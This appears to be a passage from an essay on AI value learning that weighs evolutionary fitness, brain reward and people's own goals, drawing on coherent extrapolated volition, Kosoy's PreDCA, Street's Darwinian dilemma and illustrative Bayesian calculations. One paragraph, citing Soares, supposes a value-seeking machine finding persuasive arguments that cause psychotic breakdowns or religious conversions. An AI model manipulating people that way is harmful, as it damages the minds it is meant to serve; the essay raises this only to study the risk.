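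Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, proposed in 2004, would have a machine do roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It starts from people, so natural selection affects the result only through what it made them care about. But the further the machine extrapolates, the less the starting point constrains the result. Armstrong is wary of methods that stop revising a set of values only when it meets its own standards, because the values could drift arbitrarily far before that happened. Such a method would accept an Irene who had come to care only about her genes and was glad of it. He wants the result to stay close to the person's original preferences, apart from those that rest on factual mistakes.

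Soares sees another danger in the search for what people would want. A machine looking for moral arguments that people would approve of afterwards might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Designers could restrict the machine to valid arguments, but they would have to define validity. They couldn't just ask people, because someone who had just read an invalid but extremely persuasive argument would probably call it valid.

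### Whether a machine could mistake evolution for its user

In Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the machine identifies its own user. It first works out which programs the universe is running, including those that correspond to people's minds, and which of them are agents. It then picks out the precursors, which are the agents that could have prevented the machine from existing by acting differently. Finally, it decides which precursor is the user, infers that agent's utility function and promotes it.

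Natural selection might seem to be a precursor, since without it nobody would have existed to build the machine. Kosoy's list of agents that the machine should not serve includes other AIs, aliens, animals and people who lived in the past, but not evolution. An early outline of PreDCA had the machine reject any theory of the world containing a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an AI, because such a precursor might be a hostile agent simulating the world. If natural selection counted as an agent, the machine would have had to reject the true account of where people came from.

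The 2023 version identifies the user in a way that should exclude evolution, whatever its goals, because evolution is too slow. The machine starts up in a room with the user, who sees everything it displays while a camera shows it what the user does. The machine and the user affect each other within seconds, whereas natural selection takes generations to respond. This doesn't so easily exclude the brain's reward circuits, because they are inside the user's head and therefore also in the room.

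To infer what the user wants, the machine would rely on a measure of agency. In simplified form, the score for a possible goal U is:

score(U) = K(π′) − K(U)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and π′ is the simplest policy that achieves U at least as well as the person's actual policy does. A goal therefore scores highly if it is simple to state but takes a complicated policy to pursue as well as the person does. Here are some invented lengths for the couple, in bits:

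| Possible goal | Length of the goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out their own plans | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Sweetness and sexual pleasure | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Having descendants | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Doing exactly what they do | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Fitness scores badly because a very simple policy, such as having sex often and never using contraception, would produce more descendants than the couple's behavior does. The last row is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, and it gains nothing because the goal is as long as the behavior it explains. The opposite of the couple's plans would also score badly as a goal, because almost any policy would achieve it as well as they do.

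PreDCA would therefore probably not pick evolution. But its measure assumes that people are fairly good at pursuing what they want, which a defender of the fitness reading denies. The measure could also give a high score to an unwilling addict's skill at getting drugs. Kosoy suspects that a more developed version could count some of a person's mental life as well as their behavior, which might let the machine recognize the addict's wish to stop.

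### Goals that selection shaped

Even if a machine can find people's own goals, someone may doubt that those goals deserve its help, because natural selection shaped them. The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street notes that people nearly everywhere value their own survival, feel more obliged to their children than to strangers, and think that one good turn deserves another. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their offspring, so they would soon die out. Street thinks that people inherit basic tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than complete moral judgments, and that culture and reflection also influence what they believe.

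Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. If selection shaped people's values without any connection to truths about value, their values would match those truths only by luck. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the boat's course. Realists could reply that selection favored ancestors who grasped the truth about value, but Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. Parents who care for their children tend to leave more descendants whether or not caring for children is truly good.

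Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether a claim such as "pleasure is usually good" is true or false. If it is true, selection led people toward the truth by making them value pleasure, even if no ancestor detected a fact about value. If it is false, people are badly mistaken, and realists can accept that.

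A value learner can mostly work without settling this dispute. The answer would matter if a machine promoted values because they were true regardless of what anyone thought. But a machine can help Irene look after her mother simply because Irene cares about her. Street proposes to escape the dilemma by making values depend on people's attitudes. One view of this kind says that what Irene has reason to do depends on what she would judge in reflective equilibrium, which is the state she would reach once reflection had made her judgments fit together.

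Street's argument does not favor the other levels either. Selection shaped the taste for sugar at least as directly as it shaped Irene's wish to be a midwife. The claim that descendants are what really matters is also a value judgment, and selection may well have influenced it.

### Weights and evidence

Designers who can't choose between the levels might have the machine serve all three and add up the scores. They would then need a common scale for children, pleasure and plans. Suppose they give the levels equal weight and rescale each one so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The couple are deciding whether to have a baby this year or travel, and the unscaled scores are:

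| Option | Fitness | Brain reward | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Travel | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Electrode | 0 | 1,004 | −90 |

If only the first two options are available, the baby gets 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and travel gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the machine helps the couple travel. Now suppose the electrode becomes available. It is so rewarding that the baby and travel score almost the same on reward by comparison, and it fits the couple's goals so badly that their scores on goals become close too. The baby now gets 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9, travel gets 0 + 0.002 + 1 = 1.002 and the electrode gets 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The machine switches to promoting a baby because of an added option that neither it nor the couple would choose.

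Fixed exchange rates would avoid this, but someone would have to set them, and the couple would presumably set the rate for descendants at zero. Even one person's goals may have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human values may be incommensurable in this way, and that preferences leave out much of what people's values mean. If so, Armstrong's weighted sum has the same problem. Irene may have no exchange rate between midwifery and caring for her mother, in which case a machine should help her think through the choice rather than compute an answer for her.

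Fitness and reward are more useful as evidence about people's goals. Sotala's value learner already uses reward in this way, and evolutionary history can provide a starting estimate. Suppose it leads a machine to think there is an 80% chance that the couple want a child someday. Suppose also that 90% of couples who never want children say so when asked, as do 5% of couples who do want them. If the couple say that they never want children, the probability that they do falls to

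(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If they say so again a year later, and the second answer is as informative as the first, it falls to about 1%. If the designers had given fitness its own weight, the machine would keep favoring a baby even when it was certain that the couple didn't want one.

Treating fitness as evidence protects the couple only if their answers can change the machine's estimate. If the designers relied on Alexander's theory of self-deception and expected the couple to give the same denial whether or not it was true, the estimate would stay at 80% no matter how many times the couple answered.

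Signs of low reward can also give a machine a reason to ask questions. If Irene sleeps badly and seems miserable throughout her first year of training, the machine should ask whether she still wants to be a midwife. If she has thought it over and says yes, it should help her study for her exams.
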